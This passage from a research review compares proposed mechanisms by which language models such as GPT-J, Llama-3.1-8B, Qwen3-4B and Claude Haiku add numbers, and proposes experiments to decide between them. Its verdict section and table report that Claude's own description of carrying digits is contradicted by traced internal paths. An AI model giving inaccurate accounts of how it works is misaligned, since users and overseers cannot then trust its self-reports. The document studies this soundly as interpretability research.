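| The dials and the steady term | 7.21 |
| A general-purpose summary of the same size | 6.13 |
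| A polynomial curve of the same size | 3.09 |

The dials did nearly as well as the real activations. Dials fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not, so the success doesn't come from using a very flexible curve. The dials also worked for numbers left out of the fitting. They did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so GPT-J probably stores something about numbers that the dials don't capture.

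GPT-J's mistakes can be used to test whether it adds by the school method. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A forgotten carry would make an answer 10 too low, but only in sums that need a carry. Such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low, so forgotten carries don't explain the pattern. An error in reading the answer from the dials would explain it, because numbers 10 apart have the same position on three of the four dials.

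The base-ten account passed the hardest tests on new kinds of input. Feucht and colleagues located the dials using only plain addition, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. A lookup table fitted to plain sums could not have done this, because it would have no entries for those questions. However, they had to push the activations well beyond their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer.

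They also tested the rival idea that the model goes directly round the circle of months. If so, it shouldn't need to distinguish totals of 3 and 15, since both lead to March. But when the researchers moved the relevant activations from month questions into plain sums, the two totals produced different numbers. The hidden sum was often right even when the model had named the wrong month. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's feedforward part cut it only to 86%.

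The best evidence for Haiku also comes from an unfamiliar setting. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began publication in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. However, they chose their published examples from their successes, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

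### Models that write one digit at a time

A model that splits numbers into digits faces a different problem. It writes the 9 of 95 before the 5, so it needs to know about the carry before it has written the last digit. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model works with a graded quantity and not a carry that is simply 0 or 1. If r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the column after that, and so on, the quantity is

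Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …

and the carry is Φ rounded down. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to 1. The tens column adds up to 8, and the extra 1 makes 9.

The proposal predicts when mistakes will happen. In 36 + 53, Φ is 0.9, so a small internal error could push it past 1 and turn 89 into 99. Qwen did make more mistakes when Φ was near a whole number, a pattern that a simple carry of 0 or 1 would not predict. Wen and colleagues could also read Φ from the activations, and they used such readings to detect and correct wrong digits. This is strong evidence that the activations contain Φ, but showing that the model uses it would require changing Φ inside the network.

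Dalton tried something similar with ordinary carries in Olmo-3-7B. They were easy to read from the activations but very hard to control. Dalton chose 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer for one pair early in the model's later training and for eight at the end. Directly replacing activations never did. Either Dalton searched in the wrong place or the model doesn't store a carry of this kind.

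Dalton notes that nobody has found a mechanism in a language model where changing a digit also updates the carry correctly, and therefore doubts that the published addition circuits are unique and faithful. Dalton cites Baeumel and colleagues, who couldn't adjust carries properly by patching the mechanisms they had found. In the *Parasite Features* experiments, Llama-3.1-8B added almost as well without the plane that seemed to hold its carry, which is another reason for caution. Dalton's criticism is weaker against the Clock account, which has no separate carry to update.

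### A verdict for each pair

Only the dispute between Claude's explanation and the two traced paths is close to settled. Both describe the steps the same model takes, and they can't both be right about the tens digit. Some doubt remains because the traced paths come from an imperfect replacement for the model, but the only evidence for carrying is Claude's explanation.

The Clock and the shared base-ten sum are compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the dials accounted for less of the sum in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and suspected that Llama's different type of neuron allowed other methods. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two readings. Feucht and colleagues found the same dials along with some extra ones, and the neurons they describe may perform the multiplication that the trigonometric identity requires, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. In the month, weekday and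 hour tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from each number. In plain addition, none of them separates the two numbers as neatly, so the exact calculation is still unclear.

The heuristics and the Clock overlap. "This neuron responds when the sum ends in 5" can easily be restated as "this neuron responds when the ten-number dial is near 180°". When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of periodic waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Whether to call the result an "algorithm" is partly a choice of concepts.

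The Clock and heuristics accounts may still differ on the order of events. On the Clock account, the model builds one representation of the sum and later neurons read it. If the heuristics are independent, each neuron works from the original numbers. Researchers could test this by changing the sum's dials in GPT-J from 95 to 47 and watching the later neurons. If the neurons for "90 to 99" become inactive and those for "40 to 49" become active, the heuristics are a way of reading the dials. If the neurons don't respond to the change, the model has two mechanisms. The same experiment at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B would compare the heuristics with the base-ten account.

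Haiku's lookup features could come from an addition table, which needs a separate entry for each pair of digits, or from a dial, which uses the same operation for every pair. As the "blue square" example showed, separate features needn't mean separate mechanisms. Researchers could test this by disabling the neurons behind the feature for 6 and 9, then giving Haiku 37 + 58, which also makes 95. Haiku should get worse at this sum if it uses a shared dial, but not if it uses a table.

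In the table, "compatible" means that both accounts could be true of a single model, even if researchers have studied them in different ones.

| Accounts compared | Verdict | Reason, or the experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's stated method and the rough and exact paths | Settled against Claude's explanation | The tens digit comes from an estimate, not a carry |
| Clock and shared base-ten sum | Compatible | Both find the same kind of dials in Llama-3.1-8B |
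| Heuristics and rough and exact paths | Compatible | Both combine approximate size with exact properties such as the last digit |
| Heuristics and Clock | Undecided | Change the sum's dials in GPT-J and watch the later neurons |
| Heuristics and shared base-ten sum | Undecided | Do the same at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B |
| Clock and rough and exact paths | Undecided | Disable the neurons behind "6 plus 9" and test 37 + 58 |
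| Shared base-ten sum and rough and exact paths | Undecided | Run the same test on sums and on questions about months |
| Graded carry and carry of 0 or 1 | Undecided | Raise Φ gradually from 0.9 to 1.1 in Qwen3-4B and see whether the digit changes at 1 |

Outside researchers can't run the 37 + 58 test on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't published its weights. They could build a similar replacement model for Llama-3.1-8B, whose dials and addition neurons they already know, and search for lookup features there.
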